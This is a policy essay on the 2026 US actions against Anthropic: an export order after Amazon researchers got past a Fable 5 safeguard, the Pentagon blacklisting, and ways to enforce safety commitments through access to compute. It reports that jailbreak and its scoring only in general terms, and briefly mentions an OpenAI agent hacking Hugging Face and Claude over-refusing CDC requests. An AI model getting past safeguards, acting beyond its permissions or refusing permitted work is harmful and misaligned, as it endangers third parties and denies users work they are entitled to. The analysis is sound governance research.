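Chip licences do not bind American developers at home, but the US government acted directly against one of them, Anthropic, twice in 2026. In February and March the Pentagon shut the company out of military work to punish it for refusing to drop two limits on how the armed forces could use Claude, which the Pentagon considered too strict. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models because researchers had found a way around a safeguard.

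### The June order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the public and restricted versions of one model, on Tuesday 9 June. By the end of the week government officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw.

On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, effective immediately. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models, including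 Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Customers had been able to use Fable 5 for three days before the order, and then lost access for nearly three weeks.

### How an export order reached American users

American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". An Indian engineer in San Francisco is therefore in much the same legal position as one in Bangalore. Greenberg Traurig describes the June order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular leading AI model for national security reasons, but does not identify the regulation behind it.

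Anthropic could not have complied just by checking passports at sign-up, because many people use Claude through another company's software, such as a sales platform or a coding tool, and never open an Anthropic account. Greenberg Traurig warned that these indirect uses could count as deemed exports too. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed its business customers to check the nationality of every person whose requests reached Fable 5.

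The order stretched the meaning of "export", because users of Fable 5 receive its answers but never a copy of the model. The Commerce Department has long held that renting out computing capacity is not an export, so Anthropic could have argued that answering users' questions is not one either. However, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions of this kind from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, which would have left Anthropic mainly with constitutional claims. The government withdrew the order before any court ruled on it.

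The order was also a poor fit for its stated reason, since a ban on foreign nationals does not stop American criminals, who can use a bypass just as easily. The government got a complete shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones.

### Was the bypass dangerous?

The government was concerned that people could use the bypass to get hacking help that Fable 5 was supposed to refuse. Anthropic called the problem narrow. On the day of the order, it also said the government had not given it detailed written support for its position.

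Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done for the Amazon researchers. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and cheaper models. If these results are right, taking Fable 5 offline did not hinder attackers, because they could use other models just as well. Customers who used Fable 5 for ordinary work had no equal substitute, so the shutdown hurt them most.

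Anthropic also said it had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A small bypass may unlock only harmless requests in that margin, and Anthropic thought the Amazon technique had done only that.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. Its tests showed that weaker models could match what the Amazon researchers had obtained, but did not establish what a more determined user could have obtained with the same technique. The underlying model was the strongest available at hacking, and AISI had already made some progress towards a broader bypass. Officials who learned of a flaw in the safeguards within days of the release could reasonably have worried that it was more serious than it looked.

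The best evidence that the order was excessive comes from the Commerce Department, which shut the model down. According to Anthropic, the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic did not say whether CAISI had reached that view before 12 June.

### Amazon's part

Amazon had reasons both to want Fable 5 restricted and to want it on sale. It develops rival models and had announced an investment in OpenAI. But it also invests in Anthropic, rents it computing capacity and sells Claude to its cloud customers, and it lost sales because of the shutdown.

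Anthropic says that the government "became aware" of the Amazon report, but not who passed it on. Finding and reporting a weakness is normal security work, and Amazon was a partner in Project Glasswing. After the order, Amazon helped Anthropic review the evidence and joined its effort to write a common standard for judging such weaknesses. None of this suggests that Amazon asked for the ban.

The case still gives developers a reason to be careful about which competitors test their models. Before June, the worst likely result of a rival's test was bad publicity. Now a developer could have to withdraw its best product because of a rival's report, which may make it less willing to allow the cross-testing that OpenAI and Anthropic tried in 2025.

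### What the government got

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also flags more harmless coding work than before, which made Fable 5 somewhat worse for programmers. The classifier is the order's clearest achievement, because Anthropic considered the behaviour low-risk and would probably have acted more slowly without the order.

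Anthropic also made commitments to the government in four areas:

| Area | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| Testing before release | Earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers |
| Reporting | Quick notice of serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and threat reports before publication |
| Research | Dedicated teams, and computing capacity for government testing |
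| Industry standard | Work on a shared, voluntary security and evaluation standard for leading developers |

It is harder to credit the order with these promises. Anthropic had been working with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and it described the list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. The order probably added the wider early access, the faster reporting and the extra resources to what Anthropic would have done anyway. The commitments are voluntary and Anthropic named no penalty for breaking them, but the government does not need one, since it has shown that it can take a model off the market in a day.

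Some of the harm fell on the people the policy was meant to protect. The American defenders who used Mythos 5 lost access to it for two weeks, and foreign partners waited longer. Anthropic lost sales of its newest models just after launch, and any company whose software had switched automatically to Fable 5 had to find out which of its systems were affected.

### A scale for judging bypasses

The June dispute was hard to settle partly because nobody had agreed on what makes a bypass, or "jailbreak", serious. Anthropic proposed a scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

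| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow task | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of use in an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

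The first two criteria measure how much an attacker gains, and the last two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low for capability gain, because Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic promised to start work on countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. It also set up a programme for outside researchers to report possible jailbreaks of Fable 5.

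The scale would make arguments like the one in June easier to settle, but Anthropic did not explain how to combine the four scores or who should decide when a developer and a government disagree. A jailbreak's capability gain score will fall once a weaker or open-weight model offers attackers the same help, even though they can do just as much damage. Scoring also requires comparing many models, and officials may have only a day or two to decide whether to act. Anthropic's review with the government took more than two weeks.

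### The executive order and the request to OpenAI

The administration already had a broader policy on advanced AI when it acted against Anthropic. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which, among other things, set up a clearinghouse for federal agencies to handle information about software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had worked with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies as they developed this approach, and on 30 June it promised to take part in the clearinghouse. Some of what it offered after the shutdown was therefore already under way. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government chose export law, which let it act at once and without Anthropic's consent.

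The government used a lighter method with OpenAI, asking it in the summer of 2026 to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers. This costs a developer less than a shutdown, because approved customers keep paying, and it matches the selected releases that OpenAI and Anthropic had already adopted for their strongest hacking models. A developer that has seen a competitor lose two models in a day has good reason to agree to such a request, even though it has no legal force.

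A request is also harder to challenge than an order. A company can ask a court to review an order's legal basis and the evidence for it, but a company that agrees to a request has few grounds to sue, and the customers it turns away have even fewer. Outsiders then cannot tell whether the government had a strong safety case or preferred some customers to others.

### The Pentagon's demand

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed background to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years. Throughout this period Anthropic's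 terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human making the decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

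On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency, or he might force it to provide Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods it needs. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that it was essential to it.

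Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal designations followed on 3 March.

Losing the agreement directly cost Anthropic at most $100 million a year, about a quarter of 1 percent of the $40 billion in annual revenue it was on course for by May. Hegseth's wider ban was a much bigger threat, because cloud companies and many large businesses also work for the military. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred corporate customers asked it what the measures meant for them, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and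 Drug Administration.

But the government later conceded in court that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. That ban was the part of the threat large enough to make Anthropic reconsider.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, which send challenges to different courts:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018) |
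|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | Any person |
| What the conduct is | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Where a company sues | Federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

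Under the 2018 Act, a company notified of its exclusion has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review it (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the § 3252 designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means. On 8 April, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some financial harm that it could not recover, but gave more weight to the risk of forcing the military to keep using "an unwanted vendor" of important technology during an active conflict. They did not decide whether the designation was legal.

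MeriTalk reported that the two rulings left Anthropic unable to sell to the Pentagon but free to sell to other agencies, and that contractors could use Claude for anything except Pentagon work. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the appeals court's decision a "resounding victory for military readiness". He argued that the military needs full access to any model in its sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, not to a technology company.

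In August Lin made her decision final. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had punished the company without first giving it a chance to respond. She also ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

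Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about the other law, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted Hegseth's argument that Anthropic's restrictions could endanger military operations, and the majority rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

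### Is an open restriction a supply-chain risk?

The appeals court's decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate" and "deny" in the 2018 Act. Anthropic argued that Congress had written the law against hostile states and other bad actors, so it should not apply to an American company that states its limits openly. The majority read the words more broadly. To manipulate a product can mean to control it skilfully, and to deny a use can mean to refuse it. The relevant question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", in a passage quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

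Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concluding from the same words and the law's history that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She pointed out that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a contract term that the Pentagon finds unreasonably restrictive. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, warns that the decision could turn a defence against espionage into a way to coerce suppliers.

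Henderson's point does not depend on the interests of CCIA's members, who sell to the government and want to keep control of their terms. Software licences routinely forbid some uses. If refusing a use counts as denial, the Pentagon could exclude almost any supplier whose terms it dislikes, along with everyone who uses that supplier's product in Pentagon work. A developer that publicly promises not to allow certain uses of its model risks the same exclusion.

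The Pentagon's best argument is about who should control military operations. Its officials said that Anthropic had suggested in December that the Pentagon could phone for permission if it needed an exception to one of the limits, but a commander cannot wait for a company to answer. The appeals court also noted in April that the two sides disagreed about whether existing terms allowed some recent military uses. These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which it was free to do, but they are not evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a system. Hegseth himself told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers.

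### The evidence of sabotage

The Pentagon's case that Anthropic posed a sabotage risk rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary. He wrote it on 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's limits.

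Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not dispute, contradicted this. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot open, alter or shut down the model, or see what the military asks it. The model does not change on its own. To update it, Anthropic must supply a new version, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it. The two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

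By the summer the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use, and argued instead that the company might secretly build something into a future model. Lin replied that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model and had not shown that its tests would miss such a change. She also thought the new argument undermined the government's account of its motives, because accepting the contract terms on 27 February would not have removed the fear of a hidden change.

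Katsas described a different danger, "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. This could happen without sabotage, because developers train models to refuse some requests. In 2025, for example, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But the Pentagon used a separate version whose monitoring software could not block anything, and the Pentagon could test that version on the tasks it cared about. Excessive refusals are a good reason to reject a product but weaker evidence that its supplier is a security risk.

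The government's conduct also weakens its claim. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, "we are very close here". In April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Mythos, Anthropic's strongest hacking model. The Pentagon could replace Claude for many tasks, but it apparently had no equal substitute for Mythos in hacking.

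### Comparing the two cases

| | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Supply-chain designations |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | Three days to accept the terms; no chance to answer the evidence |
| Evidence | An Amazon report; no detailed written case for Anthropic at the time | A four-page memo, written after the announcement |
| Appeal | Little access to the courts; ended through negotiation | Two courts, which disagreed |
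| What the government wanted | To keep hacking help from foreigners | To remove two limits on military use |
| Anthropic's response | It complied and tightened a safeguard | It refused and sued |
| Outcome | Controls lifted after 18 days | Still excluded from Pentagon contracts in November |

Anthropic gave way in June but not in February, which is consistent with how much each side had at stake. In June it stood to lose its most important new products everywhere, and a stricter classifier was a small concession that fitted its own policy of caution. In February the lawful part of the threat covered little of its business, and Amodei said the company could not "in good conscience" accept the demand. Refusing also brought some benefits. Amodei told staff that the public saw them "as the heroes", and Claude had risen to second place in the App Store. The Pentagon made a much larger threat than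 the Commerce Department but gained less from it.

Advance notice would probably have improved both decisions. Lin found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how Claude works and that Anthropic could easily have corrected the misunderstanding. She relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. Under that ruling, the government must notify such a company before listing it, disclose the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing, unless the government can show a particular need for urgency. In June, even two days' notice might have given Anthropic time to show that weaker models could find the same flaws.

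The government had a better claim to urgency in June, because the public was already using Fable 5 and anyone who discovered the bypass could have tried it immediately. The Pentagon's claim was weaker because it gave itself six months to stop using Claude after calling Anthropic an "unacceptable" threat to national security.

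## Could access controls enforce safety commitments?

Anthropic tightened a safeguard within three weeks of the June order, so losing access can make a developer act on safety. But the Commerce Department had published no standard that Anthropic could have met beforehand, and Anthropic's later promises carry no stated penalty. For enforcement to become routine, a developer would have to know in advance what it had promised, who would judge a breach and what the penalty would be.

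### When the threat is big enough

A developer that breaks a safety commitment gains an amount G, for example by releasing a model before a competitor does. Exclusion would cost it L, which is the earlier V − S + K added up for as long as the exclusion lasts. It suffers that loss only if somebody detects the breach, with probability d, and every supplier it could turn to then refuses it. If there are n such suppliers and each refuses independently with probability r, the chance that all of them refuse is r^n. The threat deters a developer that weighs average outcomes when:

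d × r^n × L > G

Suppose a developer would gain $2 billion by skipping promised tests, and losing access to computing power would cost it $10 billion. Suppose also that half of all breaches are discovered, and that each supplier refuses to supply the developer with probability 0.8.

| Suppliers | Chance that all refuse | Expected loss | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | $4.00bn | Yes |
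| 3 | 51% | $2.56bn | Yes |
| 4 | 41% | $2.05bn | Barely |
| 5 | 33% | $1.64bn | No |

With five suppliers, the threat would work again if the chance of detection rose from 50 to 62 percent, or if each supplier's chance of refusing rose from 80 to 84 percent. The small rise in the chance of refusing is enough because it compounds across all five suppliers.

False findings of a breach harm innocent developers and also weaken the threat. If investigators wrongly found against 15 percent of honest developers, breaking the promise would raise a developer's chance of an adverse finding only from 15 to 50 percent. With three suppliers, the breach would then add $1.79 billion to the developer's expected loss, less than the $2 billion it would gain.

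### Holdouts, owned chips and open weights

Suppliers rarely decide independently. If a law requires all five to refuse, and there is an 80 percent chance that the government enforces it, they refuse together 80 percent of the time and the expected loss returns to $4 billion. Without a law, each refusal tends to make the next less likely, because the last remaining supplier can charge a desperate customer a very high price. If four suppliers each have an 80 percent chance of refusing but the fifth has only a 30 percent chance, the expected loss falls to about $0.6 billion.

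Even 0.8 is generous for a commercial supplier, because refusing would mean giving up some of the largest contracts in the industry. But the formula assumes that one willing supplier could replace all the others. While chips are scarce, that supplier could handle only part of a large developer's work, so the developer would still lose a good deal of computing power.

A developer with its own data centres, such as Google, will never refuse to supply itself, so r for that supplier is zero and the expected loss is also zero.

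A developer that releases an open-weight model in breach of a safety commitment benefits immediately, and the model stays in use no matter how severely suppliers punish the developer afterwards. Suppliers therefore have to act before the release, when few people outside the company know what it is about to publish.

### What an enforcer needs

A large enough threat would still work badly without the following:

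- A promise that outsiders can check. Nobody can prove a breach of "we will test responsibly", but anyone can check whether an outside laboratory ran a named test before release.
- A finding by someone who neither competes with the developer nor profits from it, which rules out rival laboratories and most of the large cloud companies.
- Penalties in steps, such as a warning, then a block on new capacity, then a shutoff. Small penalties are more believable because a supplier can afford to impose them.
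- A chance to appeal, before the penalty takes effect unless the danger is immediate. The Pentagon gave Anthropic none.
- A published way to regain access. A developer that cannot get its access back has little reason to comply.

### How browsers police certificate authorities

For about 15 years, web browser makers have enforced security rules by withdrawing access. When a browser opens a secure website, the site presents a certificate, a small file that ties the site's name to an encryption key. A company called a certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the site. Each browser maker keeps a list of the authorities it trusts, and its browser warns users away from sites that rely on any other. An authority that the browser makers drop loses almost all its certificate business.

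The CA/Browser Forum, a body of browser makers and certificate authorities, publishes minimum requirements that took effect in 2012. They specify how to check an applicant and give an authority between 24 hours and five days to cancel a faulty certificate, depending on the fault. Outside auditors examine each authority every year, and authorities explain their mistakes in public reports that anyone can question.

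Public logs make many breaches easy to find. Since 2018 Chrome has required proof that an authority has entered each new certificate in independent logs. Each log links its entries mathematically, so its operator cannot remove or change one without leaving evidence. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

Browser makers had no such logs in 2011, when an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue more than 500 false certificates. Someone used one of them to spy on about 300,000 people in Iran as they logged in to Google. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not disclose it. The false certificate came to light in late August, after an Iranian user reported a browser warning. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates within days, and the company was bankrupt before the end of September.

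Google took much longer to withdraw trust from Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities. In 2015 Google found in the logs that Symantec had issued unauthorised test certificates for Google's own sites, and made it log every certificate it issued from then on. After outsiders found more faulty certificates in 2017, Google proposed to withdraw trust in stages. Symantec called the claims exaggerated, and the two companies argued in public for months. Chrome stopped accepting the last of the old certificates in October 2018. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for about $950 million and a 30 percent stake in that company.

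In 2024, Google decided that Chrome would reject new certificates from Entrust from November, although there had been no known attack. Entrust had issued certificates that broke the rules, cancelled them late and, in Google's view, failed to make the improvements it had promised. Chrome kept accepting Entrust's existing certificates. Mozilla and Apple, which make Firefox and Safari, set similar dates for rejecting new ones. Entrust sold its public certificate business the following year.

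These threats work mainly because one refusal is enough. About two-thirds of web users browse with Chrome, so a certificate that fails there is useless to most sites, even if every other browser accepts it. When any one of n companies can impose the whole loss, the chance of exclusion is:

1 − (1 − r)^n

If three browser makers each had the same 0.8 probability of refusing, at least one would refuse more than 99 percent of the time, whereas three cloud providers would all refuse only 51 percent of the time. The threat therefore gets weaker with each additional cloud provider but stronger with each additional browser maker. Google also did not need an agreement with Mozilla or Apple before it acted.

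Two other advantages would be hard to copy in AI. Withdrawing trust caused the public little disruption, because a website can get a certificate from another authority within hours, often for free. A business that has built its product on Claude cannot change models so easily. The breaches also left public traces, whereas skipping a safety test leaves none. Developers could create a trace by filing a test report with a public register before each release. Missing reports would then be obvious, but careless ones would not.

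Google's position is less reassuring because it set up its own certificate authority in 2017, the year it moved against Symantec. Self-interest is a weak explanation for its decision on Entrust, though, because the evidence was public and other browser makers reached the same conclusion. By contrast, a laboratory that accused a rival of skipping tests would usually have only private evidence.

### Commitments that could carry a penalty

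Developers have already made, or must obey, several commitments that governments or suppliers could make a condition of access:

| Commitment | Status in December 2026 | What a developer must do | What would reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Voluntary | Publish a safety framework, set risk limits, and not release a model that exceeds them | Little, since each company sets its own limits |
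| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a framework, follow it, and report serious incidents within 15 days | Whistleblowers, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | In force from January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | The auditor's report |
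| EU AI Act | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Document general-purpose models, and assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful | Inspection and testing by the EU |

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, signed the original Seoul commitments, which carry no penalty for breaking them. But California makes a large developer liable if it fails to follow its own published framework. The developer can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it.

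Fines under the state laws are tiny for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the example above, the gain from a breach was $2 billion. A supplier that suspended a customer after a finding under one of these laws could therefore impose a far larger penalty than the state can.

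The audits required in Illinois matter most for access controls because they could provide a finding from outside the industry. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require them. Auditors can read internal records that a cloud provider cannot see, but they may be lenient with clients whose fees they depend on.

Congress may replace these state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) judged that a leaked federal bill drafted by Anthropic was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

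### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU has gone furthest in attaching safety duties to access. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to reduce a model's risks, restrict its sale, or withdraw or recall it. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR.

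These powers over general-purpose models took effect as planned on 2 August 2026, although the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027 or later (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Companies that were selling a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

The Act provides several of the steps that enforcement needs. The European Commission says its AI Office, which supervises these models, prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues". If those fail, the office can demand documents and test the model. Before it requests a model's withdrawal, it may open a formal dialogue in which the developer offers commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

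The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, one of which had hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen regards this as the first time the Commission has publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents (*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

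Detection is the weak point. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended that the office have at least 160 people supervising these models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The Commission can also block a developer only from the European market. Suppose the developer in the example has a turnover of $40 billion, and Europe provides a quarter of the $10 billion it stands to lose. Losing that market would cost it $2.5 billion, and the largest fine would add $1.2 billion. With the same chances of detection and refusal, the expected loss is about $1.5 billion, less than a $2 billion gain. Other governments could make up the difference by acting on the EU's findings. A recall also has little effect on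 an open-weight model.

### Licences and supplier conditions

Under a licensing system, a developer would need a government's permission before training or releasing a model above some level of capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed this to the US Senate in May 2023, with an agency that could both grant and revoke licences. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed mandatory testing, with the government able to block or reverse releases.

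A licence would solve the holdout problem if the law also required suppliers to check for it. Heim and colleagues give the example of a compute provider that refuses to run an unlicensed model. They compare providers to airlines, which must check passengers' identities and deny boarding in certain cases. Providers could also shut down a system that copied itself from machine to machine like a computer worm, even without knowing what tests the developer had run.

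California's legislature passed similar rules in SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who could train the most powerful models and to be able to shut down those customers' work promptly. Unlike the federal proposal for identifying foreign customers, the bill would have applied to American developers.

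The effect of licensing depends heavily on who grants the licence. In 2026 the US government used its power over access once to tighten Anthropic's safeguards and once to make it drop limits on military use. An agency with the power to refuse a licence could demand either. Officials would also need a threshold that does not go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Developers could still move to countries with looser rules.

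### Chips that need renewed permission

Chip designers could build the permission into the hardware, so that a chip slows down or stops when its licence expires. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) describes such operating licences. In one version, the chip counts its operations and stops when it reaches its allowance. The owner then sends the regulator the chip's identity and a random number the chip just generated. The regulator replies with a new allowance and the same random number, digitally signed, and the chip checks the signature. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old reply. Because the owner handles the exchange, the chip never needs an internet connection.

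For example, a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need an allowance of about 7.8 × 10^21 operations to run at full speed for 90 days. A regulator could make renewal of the allowance depend on the developer filing its promised test results. This would work even if the developer owned its chips. A developer that broke its commitment would lose its computing power gradually, which would leave time for an appeal. The regulator alone would decide, so n would be one.

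There are serious objections to such controls. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue licences to everybody, and anyone who blocked renewals could stop chips working at hospitals and banks as well as at the developer. Owners with physical access to a chip may be able to bypass the counter. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips should not have "kill switches" and that building them in would help hackers and hostile states. Like location checks, these controls would also give foreign buyers a reason to choose other chips.

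Chips already in data centres would also lack such a counter and will remain useful for years. Google and Amazon design their own chips, so a government would have to impose the rule on them by law or through TSMC. Renewable permission is therefore a possible long-term measure, but it could not enforce any of the commitments developers have made so far.

### Why suppliers cannot simply agree to refuse

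Suppliers could solve the holdout problem by agreeing not to serve any developer that breaks its promises, but in the United States such an agreement could be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the Federal Trade Commission, any company can decide on its own not to deal with another, but competitors who agree not to deal with it may be running an illegal boycott, especially if they have market power together. The three largest cloud companies may have such power.

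A boycott can be illegal even if its organizers have good intentions and follow careful procedures. In the 1930s the Fashion Originators' Guild, a group of American dress designers, refused to supply shops that sold copies of its members' designs. The Guild had much of what an enforcer needs, including a register of designs, shop inspectors and hearings with a right of appeal. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1941, partly because it had set itself up as a private government with its own rules and courts.

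The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society forbade its members to bid against each other on price, and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings and bridges. The Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The lower court had not examined whether competition made engineering less safe, and the justices agreed that it did not need to. They wrote that if an industry's special features justify less competition, the industry must ask Congress for an exemption.

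The ruling applies most clearly to an agreement to slow down because competition is too dangerous. Suppliers who adopted a common safety test would have a better case, because a shared test can help buyers compare products. The Court left the engineers free to seek a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. But a test becomes much harder to defend when the companies also agree to cut off whoever fails it.

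*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) examines this problem using a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. The legal risk is low if each developer decides for itself whether to pause. It is much higher if they sign an agreement with one another, because a court might treat it as a plain restriction of output and condemn it without considering the reasons. The scheme is easier to defend if each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, but one developer's failed test still stops another's work.

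Felstead's most important point is that the features that make a pause credible also help to prove an illegal agreement. These include firm promises, a duty to notify, verification and consequences for leaving. The same is true of a joint refusal by suppliers. A company that loses such a case pays three times the damage it caused, and state governments can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

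### The waiver request and the September lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower growth in AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) summarises its three steps. Laboratories would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would coordinate, and eventually a global agreement would include China. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators at once, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could raise the chance of detecting breaches of safety commitments more than a cloud provider's monitoring from outside could.

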